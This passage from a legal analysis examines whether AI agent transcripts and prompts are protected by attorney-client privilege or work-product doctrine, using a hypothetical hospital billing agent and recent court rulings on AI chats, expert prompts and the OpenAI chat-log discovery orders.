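| Memory note (9) | Partly protected | One half repeats the lawyers' advice |
| Final output (13) | Unprotected | It reports that the appeal is in |

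The written reasoning is the hardest entry to classify. Roth and Wexler imagine a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, then writes in his diary that he robbed the bank and told his lawyer. The conversation stays privileged, but the privilege does not cover the confession in the diary. By the same logic, the physiotherapy dates in entry 6 are unprotected even though the memo discusses them.

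The lawyers' opinion of those dates is different because it is advice, not a fact the client brought to them. Courts generally protect internal company documents that pass a lawyer's advice on to employees who need it. If a billing clerk had written "counsel thinks the dates are weak", the hospital could probably black out the sentence. The better test for entry 6 is whether disclosing the passage would reveal the advice, regardless of who or what wrote it. A court following *Heppner* closely might object that neither a client nor a lawyer wrote the entry, but the insurer could then obtain the substance of a privileged memo merely because software had paraphrased it.

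### Four agents

Suppose first that the hospital's lawyers used their own agent to research and draft the memo. That agent's log has the strongest claim to protection. Roth and Wexler cite rulings that a lawyer's research in response to a client's request is privileged, and such research often involves typing revealing queries into a commercial database. Even Robbins, who opposes any new protection for AI conversations in *Against an AI Privilege*, accepts that ordinary rules apply where AI assists counsel. Oregon's bar also allows law firms, with qualifications, to let agents deal with prospective clients on their own, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The privilege can cover a person's first approach to a lawyer even if the lawyer declines the case, so an intake agent's log may deserve protection from the start.

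Suppose counsel asks the billing specialist to have an agent review two years of the insurer's refusals, so that counsel can advise on whether to sue. *Upjohn* would protect the specialist's report to counsel. *Kovel*, Rakoff's remark and the ruling on the data consultants support extending that protection to the agent's working log. The argument is weakest on necessity, because a court might decide that the agent only saved time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting as well, so the accepted cases already rest on lack of time. After *Adlman*, counsel would be wise to make the request in writing and have the agent work in a separate workspace, away from routine billing. The insurer could still obtain the refusal letters themselves.

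In the original example, the hospital has a much weaker claim to privilege over the log, because the agent came across the legal advice while doing something else. The hospital would have to hand over most of the log, but could withhold the memo and the passages that reveal it. If a billing agent could find the memo on a shared drive with an ordinary search, the insurer may also argue that the memo itself isn't privileged because the hospital had not kept it confidential, citing entry 5 as evidence. Restricting what the agent can open therefore protects the memo as well as the log.

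The email in entry 7 could also have disclosed legal advice to the hospital's opponent. If the agent had pasted a paragraph of the memo into it, the hospital would have had to rely on the rules for recovering material sent by mistake.

Finally, suppose the billing specialist gives the memo to a consumer AI tool through a personal account. These facts are closest to Heppner's, because counsel did not direct the use and a consumer privacy policy applies, so the specialist's exchange with the tool would probably be unprotected. The memo itself might still be privileged, because the privilege belongs to the hospital, and the Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that the power to waive a company's privilege rests with its management. Heppner, by contrast, was the client and made the disclosure himself.

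A user may disclose files to a desktop agent without noticing. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Alan Tillman, who represented himself against Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder on his own drive. The folder contained Airbnb's confidential files. A protective order, which limits what parties may do with material from a lawsuit, required him to certify safeguards in writing before submitting such files to an AI tool. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026, federal magistrate judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files.

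The ruling interprets the wording of one order and does not concern privilege. But a court that reasoned the same way about confidentiality would reject the argument that privileged files stayed private because they never left the user's disk. Tillman also conceded that he could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems, and most deployers couldn't either.

### Vendors and monitoring staff

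Roth and Wexler stress that *Heppner* mainly decided whether the chats were ever privileged, which is a separate question from waiver, the loss of a protection through disclosure. But Rakoff added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed in had been privileged, he waived the privilege by entering it into Claude, because Anthropic was an outsider like any other. That footnote may matter more for agents than the main holding, because agents spend much of their time reading existing documents. Read broadly, it would mean that the hospital waived its privilege in the memo as soon as the provider's servers processed it.

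Such a reading would be hard to reconcile with ordinary business practice. Companies keep privileged email on other companies' servers, and McCormack and Klapper cite long-standing authority that a service provider's technical ability to see data is not disclosure. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) also denies that using AI automatically waives privilege, and emphasises that Rakoff applied principles that do not depend on the technology. His footnote relied partly on a consumer policy that allowed training and broad disclosure. A contract that forbids training, limits staff access and requires confidentiality would give a court much less reason to find waiver.

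Roth and Wexler go further and argue that even training should not necessarily destroy the privilege. The legal test is whether the client took reasonable steps to keep a secret, which does not require studying the technical small print of an online service. That argument is more persuasive for a frightened defendant than for a hospital whose legal department can read a contract and negotiate its terms. The New York City Bar Association concludes that what it means to "disclose" something to a language model depends largely on context.

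A monitoring vendor can be a bigger problem than the model provider. The provider has to process the memo for the agent to work, whereas the vendor might need only timings and error codes. If the hospital exports full transcripts to a dashboard that the vendor's support staff can browse, it will struggle to argue that it took reasonable steps to protect the lawyers' advice. Access inside the hospital matters too, because courts often ask whether a company limited privileged material to employees who needed it for their work. An engineer investigating a failed run may need it, but it is hard to see why everyone with a login to the monitoring system would.

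Disclosure can waive attorney-client privilege without waiving work-product protection. According to Langan and colleagues, the court in *Warner* found no waiver of work product because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or disclosure likely to reach one. The memo could therefore lose its privilege if someone carelessly exported it to a vendor, but still be protected as work product.

### Lawyers' duty of confidentiality

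Lawyers owe clients a duty of confidentiality even when nobody is suing. The duty covers information about a client's case from any source, so it protects more than the privilege does. A lawyer whose agent exposes a client's file may face discipline even if a court later rules that the file is still privileged.

The American Bar Association (ABA) applied this duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Its main concern was "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter. Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* quotes its warning that such a tool may improperly reveal one client's information even if only lawyers at a single firm use it. Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* reports that the opinion requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the representation into many of these tools. ABA opinions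 are persuasive but do not bind courts or state bars.

The opinion's reasoning extends to an agent's memory. A law firm's agent might save a note about one client's settlement limit and retrieve it while working for that client's competitor, even if no model was trained on the note. Keeping a separate memory for each client would reduce the risk, and so would deleting notes when a case closes.

State bars have begun to cover AI agents explicitly in their guidance. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced its 2023 guidance and, at the request of the state's Supreme Court, covers agentic AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that the existing duties of confidentiality and supervision apply. According to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues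 AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), the Alabama opinion extends to agentic tools.

### Should AI conversations have a privilege of their own?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Robbins, a law professor at American University, argued against it in an essay that Rakoff later cited. Robbins finds four features in the established privileges: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the listener, a protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. An AI company's privacy promises are contract terms that it can change. Robbins also argues that there is no evidence a privilege would produce much public benefit, since people already confide in services that have none.

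Robbins also expects abuse. Litigants could pass damaging material through an AI tool to claim protection for it, and providers could hide their systems from regulators who need to inspect them. He would prefer laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations and what they do with them, and would have judges decide in each case how much to disclose. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege Code May Matter More Than Courts* acknowledges that privacy laws, redactions and court orders can reduce the harm of disclosure, but notes that none of them protects as broadly as a privilege.

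Some lawyers want that protection. In a 2026 Above the Law column, *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn't Be*, a practising attorney asks why the law cannot simply "speak a privilege into existence". Roth and Wexler make the strongest argument for protection. Some public defenders have so many cases that they have risked jail for contempt by refusing more, and many people accused of minor offences have no lawyer at all. A defendant with an overworked lawyer, or none, might use AI to weigh a plea offer or prepare a cross-examination. If prosecutors could read those exchanges before trial, the defendant would lose a protection that a lawyer typing the same prompts would have. Roth and Wexler note that federal judges can create a new privilege if it serves important enough interests, but say judges should do so openly and only after working out what current doctrine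 already covers.

*Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) proposes strong work-product protection for people who represent themselves. The protection would also cover the AI's answers. Vyas considers this easier to implement than extending attorney-client privilege, though such an extension "also may be advisable".

The access-to-justice argument is serious, but it concerns people seeking legal help and does little to support a general privilege for agents' logs. Under Roth and Wexler's necessity test, nearly all of the billing agent's log would remain open to the insurer, because the hospital could have consulted its lawyers without the run. The abuse that worries Robbins is also a greater risk with agents than with chatbots, since an agent can take over a whole department's routine work. If privilege covered everything that passes through an AI system, a company could keep the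 record of almost any task from a court by assigning the task to an agent.

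## When preparation for a lawsuit protects the log

Work-product protection gives the hospital's lawyers a second ground for withholding parts of the log. It depends on why a note was written and doesn't require a confidential exchange between client and lawyer, so it can cover a note that an employee wrote alone. The doctrine goes back to *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which the Supreme Court refused to make a tugboat owner's lawyer hand over his notes of interviews with survivors of a sinking. The Court thought lawyers could not prepare a case properly if their opponents could read their notes.

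Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now sets out the doctrine for federal civil cases. It covers documents prepared "in anticipation of litigation or for trial" by or for a party or its representative, who can be a consultant, an insurer or an agent (in the legal sense) as well as a lawyer. Whittamore-Mantzios (2010) points out in *Work Product Doctrine for Non-Attorney Produced Documents* that this wording extends the protection to documents that non-lawyers produce, but that the party claiming it must prove that each document meets the rule's terms.

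Anticipation of litigation is the hardest requirement for a log to meet. Many federal courts ask whether someone created the document because of an expected lawsuit. In *United States v. Adlman* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a document can pass this test even if it also informed a business decision, but not if the company would have produced it in much the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, is stricter and asks whether the document's primary purpose was to help with litigation. A document doesn't qualify just because a lawsuit followed. McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database* includes a ruling against a party that wanted to protect its damages calculations but had no evidence that it saw litigation as a distinct possibility when it made them.

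An opponent can still obtain ordinary work product, such as a chronology of events, by showing that it has a "substantial need" for the material and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A statement from a witness who has since died might qualify. Even then, the court must protect the mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories of the party's lawyer or other representative. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) describes the protection for this "opinion" work product as nearly absolute.

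Sharing a document with a vendor can waive privilege but leave work-product protection intact, because privilege is meant to keep conversations between client and lawyer confidential, while work-product protection is meant to keep one side's preparation from the other. If the hospital stores transcripts with a monitoring vendor, the insurer is hardly more likely to see them.

### Prompts written by lawyers

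Courts first applied these rules to AI prompts in copyright suits against AI companies. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers for several authors had questioned ChatGPT about their clients' books before suing. OpenAI wanted to see tests the lawyers had left out of their complaint. A federal court in northern California held that the prompts contained the lawyers' mental impressions and were therefore opinion work product. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), a suit by music publishers, the same court protected both the prompts lawyers had written to investigate Claude and the outputs they received.

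Lawyers can lose this protection by using their tests as evidence. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order that protected lawyers' prompts unless a testifying witness had used them. Where lawyers had given prompts to investigators or client witnesses to run, the witnesses' testimony waived the protection. A party that presents a few successful prompts should therefore expect questions about how many others failed.

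Opponents can also get some information about a party's AI use without learning its legal strategy. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, an AI image-generation company, for copyright infringement. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI. According to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, the judge found Midjourney's broader requests either irrelevant or barred by work-product protection.

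Lawyers also use AI to search a client's files for documents the other side has requested. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) reports that a California federal court treated such AI searches as a new form of the software-assisted review lawyers already used, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026). Courts are reluctant to let one side investigate how the other conducted its search unless there is evidence of a specific failure. Lawyers would probably not have to hand over an agent's log of such a search unless documents turned out to be missing.

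### Prompts written by the parties

In three 2026 rulings, courts let people representing themselves keep their AI chats private. One of them, Sohyon Warner, was pursuing an employment discrimination case in Michigan when the defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools. She replied that ChatGPT had only helped her draft text and that the defendants "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti treated the chats as opinion work product. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose her work to an adversary. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes his warning that a contrary rule "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern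 drafting environment".

Above the Law criticised Patti for not considering whether the provider kept the chats and trained on them. That is a gap in his reasoning, but addressing it probably would not have changed the result. Storing a chat or training on it exposes it to some risk, but seldom makes it likely that a particular opponent will read it.

In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided on 30 March, a federal court in Colorado accepted that using an AI tool technically discloses information to a third party, but thought it "highly unlikely" that an adversary would obtain that information. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the plaintiff still had to name the tool because he or she had not shown that the name would reveal any strategy.

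The *Morgan* court also set conditions for putting confidential material from the lawsuit into an AI tool. The provider's contract must:

- forbid training on what users enter;
- forbid disclosure to third parties, except where the service depends on it and the third party accepts equivalent restrictions;
- allow users to have their data deleted on request.

A party relying on these safeguards must keep written records of them. Five days earlier, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas had gone further and barred consumer AI tools for all material obtained in discovery, confidential or not, partly because nobody can practically retrieve data once a model has absorbed it. An agent would make the *Morgan* conditions harder to meet, since each outside tool it calls may be another third party that needs a contract.

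In *Assini v. Hayward*, the plaintiffs bypassed the self-represented defendant and subpoenaed his AI provider for his prompts, uploads and outputs. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports that a New York state court quashed the subpoena on 4 June. The defendant had compared his chats to notes on a legal pad or a talk with a colleague. The court followed *Morgan* and held that using a commercial AI tool does not in itself waive protection.

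A day earlier, in *Tate Group v. Legacy*, the Texas Business Court had extended protection to a principal of a company in the lawsuit who had discussed the case with ChatGPT and was neither a lawyer nor self-represented. Judge Grant Dorfman held that *Heppner*, which requires counsel to direct the work, did not apply because the Texas rule covers material that a party prepares for itself. The federal civil rule has similar wording, and McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls the work-product part of *Heppner* surprising.

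However, Dorfman let the plaintiff withhold its ChatGPT conversations but ordered it to disclose all the discovery materials and work product it had shared in them, including documents the other side had produced under a protective order. Both June rulings come from state trial courts applying state rules, so neither binds a federal judge, and Dorfman's is only a minute entry.

### An expert's missing prompts

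Expert witnesses get much less protection, because the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. The leading ruling on AI comes from *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, later captioned *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*. The foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued in 2021 over a Shell fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, alleging that floods and storms could wash pollutants from it into nearby neighbourhoods and waterways.

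CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to write an expert report based partly on documents from the defendants. Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, filtered those documents with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a cloud workspace set up for the project. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), this work ran from March to July 2025, and Oreskes served her report on 1 May. In August, CLF told the defendants about the filtering and said nobody had saved the experimental prompts. In September, Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find documents that might be relevant to a particular question.

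The defendants wanted the prompts because a differently worded prompt might have selected other documents, and Oreskes could not weigh a document she never saw. The Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co* records that in December 2025 they asked the court to compel CLF to produce its AI materials or, failing that, to sanction it for not preserving evidence.

On 18 May 2026, magistrate judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team used in producing the report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) says this appears to be the first federal decision of its kind. Farrish reasoned that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that using AI to narrow a set of documents is part of that methodology.

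Bowman and Brooke summarise CLF's two main defences. The first was a 2024 agreement that the parties would not seek each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications" from the drafting of reports. Farrish found it unclear that prompts counted as notes, and the agreement did not mention AI. The second was that CLF had already produced its search terms and had nothing more to give. But Kaurov had referred to prompts in a declaration, so Farrish ordered disclosure.

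CLF then asked the district judge, Vernon Oliver, to suspend the order, arguing that it demanded material that did not exist. According to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026), the defendants replied that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules". Oliver suspended the order on 3 June while he reviewed it. On 20 November he rejected all of CLF's objections and gave it until 18 December to comply. Minerva26 lists 6 and 11 November as signing dates, but its case timeline and the Donovan–Shell Archive's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), published on a website critical of Shell, both give 20 November.

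Oliver gave a second reason for disclosure. Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to contain the basis for each opinion, and he held that prompts used to choose which documents the expert reads are part of that basis. This reason has wider consequences than Farrish's because it requires a party to disclose the prompts with the report, even if nobody asks for them. CLF can't produce prompts that nobody saved, but it must revise its responses to account for them.

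The ruling fits older law on experts. Rule 26 protects drafts of an expert's report and most communications between the expert and the lawyers. But in *Republic of Ecuador v. Mackay* (Callahan, 2014), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the rest of an expert's file is presumptively immune as trial-preparation material.

A trial involving the manufacturer 3M shows why opponents want such prompts. In *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, Koebler (2026) reports that an expert defending the company used ChatGPT to write a report about an explosion that killed three people. The phrase in the article's title came from the expert's prompts, which the plaintiffs' lawyers asked about in court. According to Bits of Blocks, the jury awarded more than $61 million and assigned 30% of the liability to 3M, though outsiders can't know how much the prompts influenced the verdict.

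### Applying the rulings to agents

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an autonomous agent's transcript is work product. The Kansas ruling on Codex and Airbnb's files, which Robinson describes, involved an agent, but the court was interpreting a protective order. That leaves the rulings on prompts as a guide, with the important difference that Warner and the Texas principal opened a chat to work on a lawsuit, while most deployers record every agent run by default.

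A standing log of this kind is hard to describe as prepared for litigation. Under *Adlman*, the hospital would have to show that it would not have kept much the same record anyway, and it plainly would have. The committee that drafted the 1970 version of Rule 26 excluded from protection material assembled in the ordinary course of business or to satisfy public requirements unrelated to litigation. Companies have more and more such reasons to keep logs. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo creates no new legal duty. Still, a company that improves its logging in response would be doing so for compliance, which weakens any later claim that it kept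 the log for a particular lawsuit.

Some entries in a standing log can still be work product. A lawyer's email about trial strategy keeps its protection even though the company's mail server automatically copies every message. Courts should ask why someone produced the words in an entry, rather than why the recording software was on. The hospital could then protect the contents of a run that it started because of an expected lawsuit, even though the same software also records routine billing. It could not protect the log as a whole, and it would have to prove its claim run by run.

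Take the earlier example in which counsel has an agent review two years of the insurer's refusals to decide whether to sue. The rulings suggest the following treatment of that run:

| Part of the log | Likely position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Counsel's instructions | Opinion work product | *Tremblay* and *Concord* protected prompts written by lawyers |
| Written reasoning and final report | Work product, though perhaps only ordinary | The agent produced them for the lawsuit, but they may not reflect a lawyer's thinking |
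| List of files the agent opened | Uncertain | *Tate Group* required disclosure of material shared with ChatGPT, but a selection can reveal strategy |
| The refusal letters | Unprotected | They existed before the run, and the insurer wrote them |
| Name of the AI tool | Usually unprotected | *Morgan* required disclosure |
| Times and error codes | Probably unprotected | The software records them for every run |

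The list of files could cause the most argument. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), the Third Circuit protected a lawyer's selection of documents because it showed what the lawyer considered important. That reasoning applies if counsel chose the files, but less clearly if the agent found them with its own searches. An order like Dorfman's is also harder to obey without a log when an agent did the reading. A person who pastes documents into ChatGPT may remember which ones, but the hospital would need a record to know which files the agent had read.

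Rule 26(b)(3) covers material prepared "for" a party, so the hospital could seek protection for the agent's reasoning without persuading a court that software can be its representative. The rule's stronger protection, however, covers the mental impressions of a lawyer or other representative. If the agent merely applies counsel's theory to the letters, its reasoning reveals that theory and deserves the stronger protection. If the agent develops its own theory, the insurer could argue that no representative's impressions are involved. Spencer Fane expects similar disputes over chats, with opponents presenting AI outputs as compilations of facts that deserve only the weaker protection.

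If a court agreed, the insurer could try to show substantial need. Its case might be stronger than if a human had done the review, because a lawyer can question an employee under oath about why a report left something out but cannot question a model that way. The stored reasoning may be the only account made at the time. But the insurer has the refusal letters and could have its own agent analyse them, so it would have to explain why it also needed the hospital's analysis.

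The hospital has a much weaker claim to protection for the routine billing run. The agent files appeals every day and would have filed this one whether or not the hospital expected to sue. Courts have long faced a similar problem with insurers, which routinely investigate claims that sometimes end in court. Many courts treat an insurer's claim file as a business record until the insurer denies the claim or has a specific reason to expect a lawsuit. Under that approach, the insurer in the example could obtain most of the billing transcript, but the hospital could still withhold the parts of entries 5, 6 and 9 that reveal the lawyers' preparations for a lawsuit.

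A separate workspace for legal work would help with privilege and also make a work-product claim easier to prove. Spencer Fane advises litigants to label such accounts clearly. Counsel could record the expected dispute in an agent's instructions before its first run. A label added after the insurer had asked for the log would be much weaker evidence.

If a deployer is under investigation, giving a transcript to the prosecutors may waive work-product protection, because they are potential adversaries. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question do not let a company waive protection for the government alone, so a private opponent could then demand the same transcript.

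An expert who uses an agent has to plan for disclosure from the start. Kaurov ran the analysis himself, but an agent may write dozens of its own search queries and discard most of what it finds. By Oliver's reasoning, those queries would be part of the basis for the expert's opinion because they determine what the expert reads. An expert who expects to testify should therefore keep the full transcript and should not give the agent access to the lawyers' files. A party that only wants private advice can hire a consultant who will not testify. The other side can obtain that consultant's opinions only in exceptional circumstances.

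## How agent logs are obtained in lawsuits

An opponent in a US lawsuit can usually obtain an agent's log. The federal rules allow discovery of stored electronic records, regardless of what software wrote them, and privilege or work-product protection will seldom cover a whole log. No published ruling seems to address a demand for a deployer's complete agent transcripts.

Suppose the insurer sues the hospital in federal court. It alleges that the hospital's appeals hid gaps in patients' physiotherapy, and it asks for all of the billing agent's logs from the past two years.

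### The request

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows discovery of unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The insurer can easily show that part of the log is relevant, because the agent's reasoning about what to leave out of an appeal bears directly on concealment, and only the hospital has it. The hospital can reply that two years of logs would include thousands of charts, many from patients who never needed physiotherapy. A judge might well order production in stages, starting with action records for all the appeals, then transcripts for only the disputed claims.

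Under Rule 34, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", so the hospital could not withhold the transcripts merely because its provider stores them. Some federal courts define control as a legal right to the documents, while others, including trial courts in New York, also accept a practical ability to get them. A hospital that can download its transcripts from an account has control under either definition. But it may have neither the right nor the ability to get the logs that a provider keeps for its own abuse monitoring.

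The hospital normally has 30 days to respond. It must give specific grounds for each objection and state whether it is withholding anything as a result. A party usually forfeits any objection it leaves out. In the dispute over Naomi Oreskes's prompts, Shell emailed its new requests instead of formally serving them, but the environmental group did not object to that in its written responses, according to Minerva26.

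### Asking the provider instead

The insurer could also subpoena the model provider or the monitoring vendor under Rule 45, which covers outsiders to a lawsuit. But the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, bars companies that offer electronic messaging or remote storage to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, and its exceptions do not include civil subpoenas. Courts have therefore told litigants to request emails and private messages from the account holder, whom a judge can order to produce them or consent to their release. The Act does let a provider give a private litigant records about an account, such as names and times.

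The Act doesn't fit AI services well. A model provider may count as a "remote computing service", since it offers computer processing to the public. But the Act protects content held by such a service only if the provider has no authority to access that content for purposes beyond storage and processing. A consumer chatbot whose terms allow training on users' text may fail that condition. A service under a business contract that forbids training is more likely to meet it, though the provider's right to check content for misuse could still lead to a dispute over whether it does.

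The Act would not help the hospital withhold logs on its own servers, because a hospital that records its own agent's work does not offer such a service to the public. Work-product protection can also block a subpoena to a provider, as it did in *Assini v. Hayward*.

### Withholding and recovering privileged passages

If the hospital withholds privileged material, Rule 26(b)(5) requires it to make the claim openly and describe what it has withheld, in enough detail for the insurer to assess the claim but without revealing the advice. Lawyers call this list a privilege log. For the invented run, it might look like this:

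| Withheld material | Author | Who had access | Description | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo in entry 5 | Hospital's lawyers | Users of the shared drive; billing agent; model provider | Legal advice on the insurer's refusals | Privilege and work product |
| Part of entry 6 | Billing agent, drawing on the memo | Billing staff; model provider; monitoring vendor | Passage restating that advice | The same |
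| Part of entry 9 | Billing agent, drawing on the memo | Later runs of the agent | Note restating that advice | The same |

The insurer's best argument comes from the access column, because a long list of readers suggests that the hospital did not keep the memo confidential. The hospital will struggle to complete that column unless it has recorded who opened the transcripts.

An item-by-item list covering two years of runs could also have many thousands of lines, because the memo may recur in the input of each later model call. Since December 2025, the federal rules have required the parties to discuss at the start of a case how they will make these lists. The hospital could propose one line for each privileged document, covering all its copies, and a separate category for passages in which the agent paraphrased such a document.

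Redaction will probably miss some paraphrases. Software that searches for the memo's wording could remove it from entry 5 but miss the sentence in entry 6 that restates it. If the hospital notifies the insurer of the mistake, the insurer must return, set aside or destroy the material and may not use it until the court rules on the hospital's claim that it is protected. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive protection if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Litigants can argue for months about whether those steps were reasonable.

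A court order under Rule 502(d) can avoid that argument by declaring that disclosure connected with the lawsuit waives nothing. The order also binds other federal and state courts, whereas a private agreement between the hospital and the insurer would bind only the two of them. Anyone producing agents' transcripts in bulk should ask for such an order before handing over any files.

The order would not cover disclosures unconnected with the litigation. If the agent had pasted the memo into an email to the insurer months before the lawsuit, the ordinary law of waiver would determine whether the memo was still protected. Rule 502 also covers only privilege and work product, so the hospital could not use it to recover a patient's medical details.

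### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in Manhattan for copyright infringement, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their work. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses old chats for offline storage, which leaves only limited metadata, such as the date, searchable. To find every chat that mentioned The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of them. The two sides therefore agreed on a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion chats and later asked for 120 million, but eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

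The publishers picked the chats from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began removing personal details from them. According to Anderson Kill, the sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and enterprise chats.

In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work. The publishers wanted all 20 million and accused OpenAI of reneging on an agreement, which OpenAI denied making. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were likely to match their request, or between 200 and 1,200 chats in the sample.

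Magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, she reasoned that chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. She took users' privacy seriously but found that three safeguards protected it sufficiently: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order already in force. She also cited *Concord*, in which Anthropic had to produce a complete sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the court in that case had not had to weigh users' privacy. A second order, which OpenAI (2025) challenged in December, gave the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

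District judge Sidney Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had argued that Wang should have chosen the least burdensome way to get the evidence, but Stein found no authority that required this. OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the Second Circuit overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations before anyone had determined which were relevant. Stein distinguished secret recordings from chats that users had "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI, as quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*.

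OpenAI's proposal would have protected the privacy of nearly everyone in the sample. But OpenAI, as the defendant, would have run the search, and the publishers could not have checked what it missed without seeing the other chats. A neutral expert might have solved that problem with less exposure of users' chats.

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes these logs as recently discovered and reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference.

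On 9 July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs. Their motion, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), also asks for a finding that the logs contain substantial copying, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting chats and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content. These are allegations, and the court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

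Stein's ruling concerned consumer chats, but its reasoning on relevance could easily apply to agents. If the hospital argues that its agent normally reports gaps in physiotherapy, it puts the agent's ordinary conduct at issue, and the insurer can ask for logs of runs in which nothing went wrong. The hospital would have a better privacy argument than OpenAI had, because ChatGPT's users typed their own words into the service, whereas the hospital's patients confided in their doctors and many would not know that an agent had read their charts.

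### Removing names from an agent's transcript

In an agent's log, the details that identify people are often the evidence. If the hospital blacked out the recipient of the email in entry 7, nobody could tell whether the agent had sent the chart to the insurer or to a stranger. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports a similar complaint from the publishers, who say that OpenAI's billions of redactions obscured the names of news outlets and reporters and made the sample hard to search.

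A redacted log may still identify someone. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary critical of Wang's order, argues that researchers can link much of almost any "anonymized" dataset back to individuals with a little work. The insurer could identify the patient even more easily. Without the patient's name, record number and date of birth, the hospital's transcript would still describe a refused lumbar MRI, a course of physiotherapy with its dates, and an appeal filed at 14:32. The insurer's own claims database would probably contain only one match. The insurer could then learn about the patient's depression from entry 4, including any treatment it had never paid for.

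If the hospital replaces a patient's name with the same code throughout, the insurer's experts can follow the case from chart to appeal, but every fact they connect makes the patient easier to recognise. Using a new code in each entry would protect the patient's identity better but make the transcript much less useful as evidence.

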